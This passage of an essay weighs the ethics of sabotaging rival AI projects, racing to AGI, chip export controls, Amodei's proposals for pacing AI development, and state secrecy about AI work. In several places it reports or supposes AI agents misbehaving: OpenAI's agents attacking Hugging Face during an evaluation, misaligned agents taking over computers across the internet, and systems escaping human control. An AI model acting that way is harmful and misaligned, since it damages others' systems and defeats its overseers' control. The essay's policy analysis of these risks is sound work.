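It permits the deaths only if they are proportionate to the good that the attack achieves, and the value of a delay depends on what people can do with it. In A's case, a year might be enough to negotiate limits or make the system safer, or B might simply rebuild. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that developers can return to the last version they saved before the sabotage. If the company keeps copies elsewhere, destroying the building could kill 400 people and delay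 the project by much less than a year. The planners also have to compare the options. Destroying the site would delay the project eleven months longer than disrupting the training would, and those eleven months have to be worth 400 lives.

A also has to consider how B might respond. Suppose destroying the site would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills 100 million people from 3 percent to 2 percent, saving a million lives on average. If the attack also carried a 1 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that killed 100 million, the expected gain would disappear. When the two disasters are equally bad, the attack is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of one by more than it raises the risk of the other, and A's planners would be guessing at both numbers. The 400 deaths barely affect this calculation, and a planner who relied on it alone would soon stop considering the hospitals,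 so the rule against attacking civilians has to be a separate requirement.

On these figures, A might be justified in disrupting the training if its fears are well founded and B has refused serious offers to negotiate, but destroying the site would be very hard to justify.

A's warning gives B a chance to move the hospitals' records, which is a moral advantage of open threats over secret plans. Delaney lists building data centres in remote places, away from critical infrastructure, as a way to make sabotage less deadly. B might instead move more hospitals' records in, hoping that A will be ashamed to strike. B would then share the blame for any deaths, but A would still have to give those deaths full weight because the patients would not be to blame.

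### Is a threat against machines exempt?

The wrongful intentions principle rules out a conditional intention only if the act itself would be wrong. Defenders of sabotage can therefore reply that disabling machines to prevent a catastrophe would not be wrong, so the principle does not rule out intending it.

This reply is correct, and it also removes Kavka's other difficulties. A good president can sincerely intend to disrupt a training run if doing so would be justified, so she doesn't have to bluff or try to become more vengeful. But the reply covers only attacks that would pass the tests A's planners had to apply, and the threat may need to go beyond those attacks to work.

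Abecassis distinguishes *deterrence by denial*, which discourages an act by making it likely to fail, from *deterrence by punishment*, which threatens harm that would outweigh the gains even if the act succeeded. Sabotage of an AI project is meant as denial, but if it only delays the project, a government that expects world dominance at the end may accept the delay. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr add that a state that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so a state may as well try. This slightly overstates the point, because a state that tries and fails has also wasted the money, but the threat of sabotage is still a weak deterrent to a government that expects to dominate the world if its project succeeds.

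A state whose sabotage fails to deter would be tempted to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unconnected with AI. Dworkin's comparison would then count against such a threat. When a state attacks a city's power supply to put pressure on the government, the attack works because civilians suffer. If they had their own generators, the attacker would have to hit something else. Threatening such an attack uses innocent people to control their rulers, so it is wrong under the wrongful intentions principle, just as the threat against Soviet cities was.

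Mazarr says neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and the most extreme responses in Delaney's review include nuclear strikes. As evidence that vague threats can deter, Hendrycks and Khoja mention that American generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear force. This also means that sabotage could start a nuclear war, even if the state responsible would never launch a nuclear strike itself. Hatz describes a 2022 proposal by Baum and colleagues to deter attacks on AI infrastructure by threatening retaliation. If one country threatens sabotage and the other threatens to punish it, a crisis could end with both governments feeling obliged to carry out their threats.

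A saboteur doesn't intend a nuclear war but, like a developer of superintelligence, may recklessly endanger people who never agreed to the risk. It also relies on its own nuclear arsenal to deter all-out retaliation, so anyone who thinks nuclear deterrence is immoral will find it harder to see MAIM as a morally clean alternative.

A government could promise never to do more than disable machines. Like the "scrupulous retaliation" that Kavka doubted would deter, this limited threat might fail, because a rival that believes the promise knows the most it can lose and may decide to go ahead with its project.

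### Detection, thresholds and restraint

MAIM exposes many people to danger, and its defenders say this is worth accepting because the threat will prevent something worse. They are right only if each state can tell what its rival is doing, the rival knows what would provoke an attack, and both states, including the one making the threat, are willing to hold back.

Satellites can find a very large data centre, but they can't show what the computers inside are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues more generally that a rival's progress is harder to observe than MAIM assumes. Abecassis notes that even developers can't predict what their next model will be able to do, and that its abilities can grow after training. Foreign spies have to judge those abilities with less information than the developers have.

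Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs to know when its rival has gone too far to make a credible threat, but it gets that knowledge from the inspections that the threat is supposed to bring about. Spies might supply enough information at first, especially since security at AI laboratories is lax. But if their intelligence is poor, a state could bomb a project that was years from success.

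Hendrycks and Khoja favour setting the threshold at an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own, as distinct from today's use of AI to help human researchers. But a company could move from one to the other over many months, with no clear event like a nuclear test for a rival to object to. Abecassis also cites the view that a recursion could happen too quickly for anyone to respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give it months to years. Nobody has seen one, so the disagreement can't be settled yet.

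Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a threat can work without a precise limit, just as vague words like "reasonable" work in law. Delaney gives the example of Russian pilots near NATO territory, who are careful even though they don't know exactly what would get them shot down. These comparisons are persuasive about deterrence but less so about fairness. A driver who isn't sure what counts as reasonable speed can slow down until he is certain he's within the law, and a court will hear his side before it punishes him. An AI company can't easily do the same, because ordinary improvements in its systems' programming also bring them closer to doing AI research. The state judging the company would also be a rival that could gain from a harsh verdict.

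The least certain requirement is restraint. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (April 2025), Peter Wildeford and Delaney expected that China might race ahead with its own AI while threatening to sabotage America's. In his later review, Delaney says this would probably provoke the United States to escalate, but that a China frightened enough to attack would probably also accept limits on itself. Abecassis reports that in two tabletop exercises, where people play governments in an imagined crisis, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects. Development slowed on both sides but continued. He admits that the sample is small, and players don't have to live with the results. Still, the exercises suggest that the two countries could keep sabotaging each other indefinitely, growing angrier without stopping either project.

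Delaney gives rough odds for the whole argument, assuming that America leads and China is the one making threats:

1. He puts the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power to an American superintelligence at about 70 percent.
2. If it did, he puts the chance that its sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months at about 60 percent.
3. If that happened, he puts the chance that the United States would back down, rather than risk a world war, at about 60 percent.

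Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM correctly describes what will happen. They also imply about a 17 percent chance (70 percent of 60 percent of 40 percent) that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down. That wouldn't always mean war, because the United States might move its projects underground and carry on. But if serious attacks began, there would be a 40 percent chance that the threat had failed to stop the other side. The numbers are one researcher's guesses, and a government that doubted them would need better ones before relying on MAIM.

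### Is sabotage a last resort?

Just war theory requires a state to try reasonable alternatives before it uses force. Hendrycks and Khoja can argue that an escalation ladder follows this rule because a state starts with the mildest measures. But even those measures are hostile acts, and several people have proposed policies that would not require any.

Mazarr recommends that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also watch the other closely, keep up in AI development and make its society better able to withstand AI-related harm. He advises hiding, dispersing and protecting data centres, the opposite of what MAIM recommends. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), also from RAND, Frelinger and Mueller similarly want the United States to be able to get through the arrival of AGI safely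 without needing to win the race or slow it down. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers rivals' fear that the first country to have powerful AI would use it to "trample" them, and how the leading country might reassure them.

None of these policies can force a rival to stop a dangerous project. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no country ever gets a sudden, overwhelming lead. If he is right, states have little reason to sabotage each other. But promises may not help much if one country does gain a decisive advantage, because it could break its word without being punished. Protecting one's own data centres also doesn't stop a rival from losing control of its system. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary states won't accept voluntary limits unless someone can detect and stop violations, and they see the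 threat of sabotage as a way to build that enforcement.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, include preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race, but allow that "carefully crafted deterrence measures" might have a place beside international cooperation. Deterrence would fit best as a way to enforce an agreement. Abecassis suggests earlier limits that outsiders can observe more easily, such as limits on making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. If the United States and China both signed such an agreement, each would have accepted the limits in advance, inspectors could look for violations, and the state threatening to act would be bound by the same rules. The limits would also delay some of AI's benefits.

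The idea is older than MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, called in TIME for an international ban on training the most powerful AI systems, and said the countries that joined should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in a country that had not signed. Such a country has not accepted any limit, so an airstrike on its data centre would need the same justification as any other preventive attack.

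## Is a state justified in racing to build advanced AI first?

A government that fears a rival's AI project can also try to finish its own first, and many people in Washington would rather do that than threaten sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a state *races* if it makes decisions about AI mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. Such a state avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors. A country isn't racing in this sense just because it subsidises AI research or hopes its companies will outsell foreign ones.

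### The case for racing

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the argument for racing in his essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, thought China could still build it first, and wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Later that year a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, called victory "imperative" for the United States and its allies and promised to remove regulations that stood in the way.

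Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, find four assumptions behind these recommendations:

1. Developers can build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while competitors don't will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage.
4. Another state is already racing, or probably will.

If all four are true, a state that holds back leaves its citizens at the mercy of whoever doesn't.

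Supporters of racing also respond to safety concerns. They argue that if AI will cure diseases, each year of delay means more deaths. Slowing down may not even help with *alignment*, the work of making AI systems act as their designers intend, because researchers need powerful systems to study and may need them as assistants. Aschenbrenner's best argument is that a country with a comfortable lead can use part of it to work on safety for a few months at the critical moment, whereas a country level with its rival can't risk a pause.

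### Whose good would victory serve?

These are mostly arguments about national interest. A government owes its citizens more than it owes foreigners, and few people think it wrong for a country to want a stronger economy than its neighbours. But a decisive strategic advantage would give one state power over every other, and the people living under that power can fairly ask for a justification based on their interests too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the moral case for racing therefore needs an extra premise, that the world as a whole would be much better off if this particular state won.

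The best case for that premise is the risk of permanent dictatorship, which people can fear without believing that American dominance would be wise. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police officers and clerks, who could desert or refuse an order. Superintelligent systems could replace them all, and Aschenbrenner feared that totalitarian rule might then last indefinitely. Rendall had argued against Nye that even a long tyranny would leave descendants who could recover from it. That argument is less reassuring if the tyrant no longer needs anyone's obedience, so the fear of losing is more reasonable in an AI race than it was in the Cold War.

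Fearon's doubt that anyone could hold such power to account applies to elected governments too, and Rendall and colleagues argue, against Aschenbrenner, that an American monopoly might empower dictators at home. Claiming that an American victory would be better for the world requires comparing how the two governments would behave once nobody could stop them, and today's elections and courts are only partial evidence of that. People in India, Brazil or Nigeria have good reason to hope that neither government gets such power. The moral argument is a strong reason to prevent a dictatorship from dominating the world, but a much weaker reason to try to dominate it first.

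### How racing adds to the danger

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (December 2024) that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. They start from the beliefs that motivate the race, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this. If so, a rival that is about to lose has a reason to attack before the leader finishes. A system strong enough to defeat any army would also be very hard to control, and the few people in charge of it would no longer need to fear voters or courts. All three dangers grow with the military advantage, so supporters of racing can't answer the argument by claiming that the advantage would be larger.

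Rendall and colleagues give a slightly different list of three risks: a state that races might lose, provoke a war, or help create a system that nobody controls. The risk of losing deserves more attention than it usually gets, because recommendations to race tend to assume that the racing country will win.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain how speed makes loss of control more likely. A developer is safe as long as its AI's abilities stay below the level the developer knows how to handle. Safety research raises that level, and tests show how close the AI is to it. But the tests only help if the developer can stop when they show that the next system would be too dangerous, and a state determined to finish first can't stop. Much of today's safety research consists of such tests, so a race makes it far less useful.

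Faster development also gives researchers less time to study each model before a more dangerous one replaces it. If development runs twice as fast, they have half as long with each model and learn less from it. This partly answers the claim that alignment research depends on frontier AI, because researchers need time to study powerful systems as well as access to them.

In the 2016 paper *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which each team can go faster by skipping precautions. In their model, the danger can rise with the number of teams and with how much each team hates the idea of another winning. It can also rise as the teams learn more about one another's progress, perhaps because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to gamble. Openness alone may therefore not make a race safer.

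Even a winner whose AI did exactly what it was told would not be safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four catastrophic risks that alignment doesn't remove:

- The people who control the AI might misuse it.
- A rival might start a preventive war.
- Rapid disruption might overwhelm one institution after another until society collapsed.
- Competition might lead people to hand over decisions to machines bit by bit, until they could no longer take them back.

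Reducing these risks takes laws, treaties and public argument, which nobody can speed up much.

They also doubt that building advanced AI first would let a state dominate its rivals. If AI improves in many steps, a one-step lead may not be enough, and a state might need to be fifteen steps ahead. A lead that large would be hard to keep, because a rival that has fallen behind could steal the leading model. People who study computer security generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale, and only level five would stop a determined effort by a major state.

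### The race as a game

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the argument for racing as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. The table shows their payoffs for one state, followed by an alternative set that gives more weight to loss of control. Higher numbers are better, but the numbers are illustrative, and in the prisoner's dilemma only their order matters.

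| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Counting loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| You race, the rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| You hold back, the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state should race. Racing gives it 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races.

With the other payoffs, the best choice depends on what the rival does. A state that races alone still risks losing control of its AI, so mutual restraint is now the best outcome. Let p be the probability that the rival races. Racing is worth 3(1 − p) + p on average, which is 3 − 2p. Holding back is worth 4(1 − p), which is 4 − 4p. Racing is better only if 3 − 2p is greater than 4 − 4p, so p must be above one half. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate if it expects the other to.

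The result depends on which payoffs change. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first lower the value of a two-sided race from 2 to 1, because of the added danger, and a state should still race whatever its rival does. They then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because victory may not be decisive. They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, but this is only just true, since racing now equals holding back if the rival holds back and still beats it if the rival races. The conclusion changes only when they raise the value of mutual restraint to 5, arguing that cooperation would reduce several risks at once. A state should then race only if the probability p that its rival races is above two-thirds. The central disagreement is therefore over whether a state would be better off if nobody raced than if it raced alone and probably won.

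So far p has been fixed, but racing may frighten the rival into racing too. Suppose the rival has a 90 percent chance of racing if you race and a 60 percent chance if you hold back. Racing is then worth 1.2 on average and holding back 1.6. Holding back is therefore better, even though the rival will probably race either way.

Holding back alone may also be worth more than the 0 in the table, at least for a state that starts ahead and can catch up. If it is worth 0.5, racing is better only when p is above two-thirds.

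### If the rival is sure to race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race. The answer depends on how the state rates the possible outcomes and how likely they are. Suppose a government rates loss of control at 0, its own victory at 100 and its rival's victory at 20. If it holds back, the rival builds superintelligence alone, with a 10 percent chance of losing control, so holding back is worth 18 (90 percent of 20). If both race and nobody loses control, each is equally likely to win, so the average value is 60. Racing is therefore worth 60 multiplied by the chance of keeping control. This is more than 18 if the chance of losing control in a race is below 70 percent, and in that case this government should race.

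If the government thought life under its rival would be less terrible, and rated it at 60, it should stop racing once the risk passed about 33 percent. The decision depends at least as much on how much a government dreads defeat as on how dangerous AI is. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that officials might come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control, and by this calculation they could do so without making an arithmetic error.

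The calculation gives a very different answer for someone in a third country, who never agreed to the risk. If she rates either side's victory at 60, a race by the rival alone, with its 10 percent chance of losing control, has an expected value of 54 to her. A second racer could make her better off only if the chance of losing control fell below 10 percent. Since racing makes developers less careful, a second racer would almost certainly leave her worse off. A case for racing can therefore be sound as national self-interest and still fail as a moral argument, even when the rival is certain to race.

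### Is China racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge University researcher, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that neither China's public statements nor the available evidence about its spending shows it racing to AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors work for technology companies, which may gain from the story, as Bryson and Malikova argued in 2021.

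Other evidence supports this. Researchers still move between the two countries, and Chinese companies give away their best models, which would be strange in a secret national programme. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national security site, describes many Chinese companies competing fiercely to make models that are good enough, cheap and quick to spread through industry. The article puts the American lead at only two to three months, well below Epoch AI's average of seven, and argues that wide use will matter more than being first.

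The evidence on the other side is also substantial. Beijing's 2017 plan aims for world leadership in AI by 2030, and Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, said in September 2025 that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. A company that is behind can use free models to undercut the leader's prices, so giving them away proves little about what China would do if it were ahead. China also has far fewer advanced chips, and its government may look relaxed only because it can't get enough of them. Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to what China says and does in public.

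Some of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb feared that Germany would get there before them. Late in 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that the German programme was nowhere near a weapon. The fear had been reasonable in 1939, but it was wrong by the time the American programme was at its largest. That is no reason to assume the same of China, but it shows that a state can keep racing for years against a rival that isn't competing.

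Whether China is racing now also doesn't settle whether it would race if the United States held back. ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to avoid the wind. Besides distillation, they copy methods that American laboratories have already proved and pick up ideas from published research. Without this help, ChinaTalk estimates, China would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven. An American slowdown would therefore slow China too, whatever its government wanted, until China caught up. After that, China's pace would depend heavily on its government's intentions.

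This evidence makes it more likely than not that Beijing isn't yet racing to superintelligence, but we can be less confident about what Beijing would do if it saw a chance to win.

### The hydrogen bomb

The United States faced a choice like this after the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949. Some physicists and officials wanted a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Commission consulted its scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, and all eight who attended the October meeting opposed the programme.

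Their reasons were partly moral. Six of them wrote that a weapon with no limit on its power might become "a weapon of genocide", and that the United States should never build one. They hoped an American refusal would set an example. They also thought refusing would be safe, because America's large stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviet Union built the weapon and used it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it, and thought the United States could probably detect any test that broke the pledge.

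President Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb would go ahead. He had met his three senior advisers about it that day for only a few minutes. By one official's account, he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and said that in that case there was no choice. He never proposed a ban to Stalin. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller thermonuclear device in August 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

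Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bomb and later became the country's best-known dissident, doubted that restraint would have worked. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin already understood what the weapon could do and would have built it regardless, and that if the Americans had stopped, Stalin would have suspected a trick or tried to exploit their stupidity. In the game's terms, Sakharov thought p was close to one whatever Truman did. He was better placed to judge than most, though he worked in a weapons laboratory, not in Stalin's office. Stalin died in March 1953, before either of these Soviet tests, and nobody knows what his successors would have done with an American offer.

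Even if Sakharov was right, Truman might have been able to wait. Herbert York, who directed one of the American weapons laboratories, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have held back until it detected a Soviet thermonuclear test. It would then have been behind for a short time at most, and its atomic bombs would have deterred an attack meanwhile. York's argument depends on detecting the rival's move and surviving a period in second place, but not on trusting Stalin.

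Both conditions are harder to meet with AI. No test explosion would reveal a Chinese superintelligence, and if the decisive advantage is real, the state that comes second might never catch up. In one respect, though, the United States is better placed than it was in 1949. It was ahead in atomic bombs then but didn't know how to make a hydrogen bomb, whereas today it leads in both AI and the chips that AI needs, so it can slow down a good deal before it falls behind.

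### Export controls

A country that races also tries to slow its competitors. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Supporters of racing value these controls because they lengthen the American lead. People who want to develop AI more slowly may value them even more, since a longer lead can leave more time for caution.

Export controls on chips are much easier to defend than sabotage. A state has no general duty to sell its best technology to a rival, and refusing to sell chips kills nobody directly. But some of the harm falls on ordinary Chinese people, because the chips China can't buy might have run a hospital's diagnostic software as easily as a military model.

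A stronger objection is that the controls may provoke the race they are meant to help the United States win. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), published in the Chinese state-run magazine Beijing Review, the sociologist Edemilson Paraná argues that American restrictions strengthen China's efforts to become self-reliant, and that Chinese advances then convince Washington that it needs tighter restrictions. This is the security dilemma again, applied to industrial capacity instead of weapons. Like the critics of the phrase "AI cold war", he thinks that talk of a race can help cause one.

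Paraná describes a real mechanism, but it isn't clear how much the controls affect Chinese policy. Beijing wanted its own chip industry before 2022 and would probably still want one if the controls ended. The Cipher Brief article cites the shrinking gap between the models as evidence that the controls have failed, but the gap might have closed completely without them.

American policy has also been inconsistent. Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States hasn't consistently raced, since Washington has repeatedly loosened the controls, for example by allowing sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. In November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. These changes would make it hard for Chinese officials to tell whether Washington wanted to win a race or sell chips.

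### Slowing down while ahead

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September by the head of one of the leading AI companies, called for a slowdown for two reasons. Progress had sped up sharply since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown Amodei what a group of badly aligned agents could do. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group might take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

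Amodei wants companies to take enough time to align and protect their models, without stopping training altogether. He proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, so that they could check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
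3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. As NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports, he thinks any agreement has to deal with the risk of secret cheating.

He saw little point in earlier calls for a pause because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He thinks today's models are worth studying and that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

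The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei still wants the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China, by limiting access to chips and chipmaking equipment and better protecting models from theft and copying. His plan is close to Aschenbrenner's 2024 recommendation to build a lead and then use some of it for safety. But Amodei wants a year or two, and the lead is about seven months. Even ChinaTalk's figure of 13 to 14 months, which assumes China could no longer follow closely, would only just cover one year.

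Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States has room to slow down because its real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A country with more chips can run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, and can put more AI workers into its economy and, if necessary, its armed forces. This advantage grows as AI takes over more work. The argument would be considerably weaker if export controls failed, or if China pooled its computing power and the United States couldn't, and Parrack considers both possibilities.

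ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion about two kinds of slowdown. Limits on computing power, or on the use of AI to do AI research, would reduce the US lead but probably not eliminate it. If companies instead held each finished model back for another six months of testing, Chinese companies would wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might stay the same or widen. But holding models back would not prevent accidents inside the laboratory, such as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation.

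Leaders of rival companies, including Altman, Musk and Hassabis, quickly supported Amodei, and Altman said that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that President Trump opposed a slowdown because he believed America had to keep its lead, and that he said "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy (2026) agreed with the president in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, published in the British online magazine UnHerd.

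Other critics thought Amodei had conceded too much to the idea of a race. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that democracies need enough AI to defend themselves and that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh those, he sees no reason to assume Americans would still control it.

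At the end of November, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how carefully people build it, so building it is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. This is a fair criticism of calculations that treat the risk as a given number, including the ones above. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that he proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a model could build its own successor without human involvement. Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay is a sacrifice for a company with competitors, but it is a small part of the year or two he had asked for.

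Dario Amodei wrote that a pause was neither feasible nor desirable, because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The forecaster Eli Lifland replied the next day, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), that one country can't slow down for long enough on its own. He estimates that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race whatever happened, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

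Lifland's plan handles uncertainty about China better than either racing or a unilateral slowdown. It tests China's willingness to hold back at a time when the United States could still cope with a refusal. As Sakharov saw, though, the other government may take a pause for a trick or a sign of weakness. The United States would also need to notice quickly if China was using the talks to catch up.

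Anthropic hopes to set an example of responsible development that other companies will copy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that this requires Anthropic to stay near the front, which encourages its competitors to go faster, and he thinks its standards are still far too low to justify that. If he is right, American companies would keep racing each other even if the United States stopped racing China, so restraint would require domestic law as well as a treaty.

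Chinese comment on Amodei's plan was hostile. Alberto quotes the Global Times, which described the plan as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly and exclude China from governing AI. The accusation is partly unfair, since the plan's third step invites China to take part, but it has some basis, because China would have to accept a slower pace while it is behind and while the United States continues to withhold chips. In 1963 Beijing made much the same objection to a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which it denounced as a way to protect the countries that already had the bomb. It tested its own bomb the following year.

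Any offer that China might accept would have to include something it wants, most obviously access to chips. If Washington offered to ease its chip controls in return for limits on both countries and inspections, the controls would have a purpose that Beijing could share. They would also be easier to justify than a permanent attempt to keep China behind. Truman never learned how Stalin or his successors would have answered an offer. China might refuse one, but Washington would learn more about p from its answer than from another year of studying Chinese speeches.

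## When may states and companies keep AI work secret?

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, each would have to let the other see some of its laboratories' work. What they may reasonably hide depends on the kind of information. *Technical knowledge* is whatever would help a rival or a criminal, such as a training method or a model's *weights*, the learned numbers needed to run it. The *existence and purpose of a project* can be disclosed separately, since a government can announce that it is trying to build superintelligence without explaining how. A third kind of information concerns *failures and dangers*, such as an AI agent breaking into someone else's computers. A company with good reasons to keep its weights secret may be tempted to give the same reasons for hiding an accident.

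### Bok's tests

The philosopher Sissela Bok gave the best-known account of when secrecy is justified in *Secrets* (1982). She thought that a lie always needs an excuse but a secret doesn't, because people need some control over what others know about them. She therefore rejected any general presumption for or against secrecy. Power changes this, because officials and companies that act in secret escape the judgment of the people they affect. They have to justify their secrecy, and Bok's argument comes down to three questions for them:

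1. Could you achieve your aim with less secrecy?
2. Would you accept it if others kept the same kind of secret from you?
3. Could you defend the practice in public, even if you can't reveal the secrets themselves?

A police force can publicly defend its use of unmarked cars. It can announce that it uses them and let citizens debate the practice without revealing where the cars are today.

A laboratory that keeps its model weights secret does well on all three questions. No more open method would keep them from criminals, the laboratory expects its competitors to do the same, and it can publicly acknowledge the practice. A hidden project to build superintelligence does badly, because citizens can't debate a programme they have never heard of. The managers of the Manhattan Project hid it so well that Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. They had the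 excuse of a war, but people everywhere have a stronger claim to know about an AI project that might escape control. Hiding failures usually does worst, since any company would want to know that a competitor's agents had broken into its servers.

### When physicists stopped publishing

In early 1939, soon after German chemists split the uranium atom, Leo Szilard asked physicists in the United States, Britain and France not to publish their measurements. Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, saw that if each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb could follow. Enrico Fermi thought the danger remote but agreed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused, and his team published in *Nature* in March and April. Within days of the April paper, two Hamburg scientists wrote to the German army about a possible nuclear explosive.

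A voluntary pact like Szilard's fails once a single important member stays out, because the others lose credit for their discoveries without protecting anyone. After one did, Fermi and Szilard published too. The pact worked better in 1940, when Germany was at war and American scientists set up a committee to hold back sensitive papers. Szilard had already persuaded Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite, got a discouraging result and chose heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them, but Fermi's measurement would probably have exposed the mistake.

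By hiding their results, however, the American scientists revealed their bomb project. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals in a library in Voronezh and found that the leading fission researchers had stopped publishing. He correctly concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies had already sent better evidence from Britain, so his letter may not have changed much.

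AI companies have also begun to publish less. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying its most valuable papers on generative AI by six months. Companies have commercial reasons to withhold research, so a gap in their publications is weaker evidence of a weapons programme than the lack of fission papers that Flyorov noticed in 1942. A government that mistakes a firm's trade secrets for a weapons programme may start one of its own.

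### Bohr's open world

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had advised the Manhattan Project, thought secrecy between governments was the greater danger. In 1944 he urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell Stalin about the bomb before they used it, and to start talks on controlling it. They refused, and in September they called for inquiries into Bohr. In June 1950 he wrote an open letter to the United Nations calling for an "open world", in which every country would have full access to information about the others. A government that can see what its neighbour is doing doesn't have to arm against the worst case. The Korean War began about two weeks later, and the letter had little effect.

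Bohr proposed mutual openness as an answer to the security dilemma, but it would have required more of the Soviet Union than of the United States. American observers travelling freely in the Soviet Union would have seen the prison camps as well as the laboratories, and Stalin's rule depended on hiding both. American officials also saw the secret of the bomb as a bargaining chip, and Bohr wanted them to offer it while it still had value. By 1950 the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb. China's government today also has more to lose from openness than the American government, whose budgets and court cases are already largely public, so Beijing may see a demand for mutual openness as one-sided.

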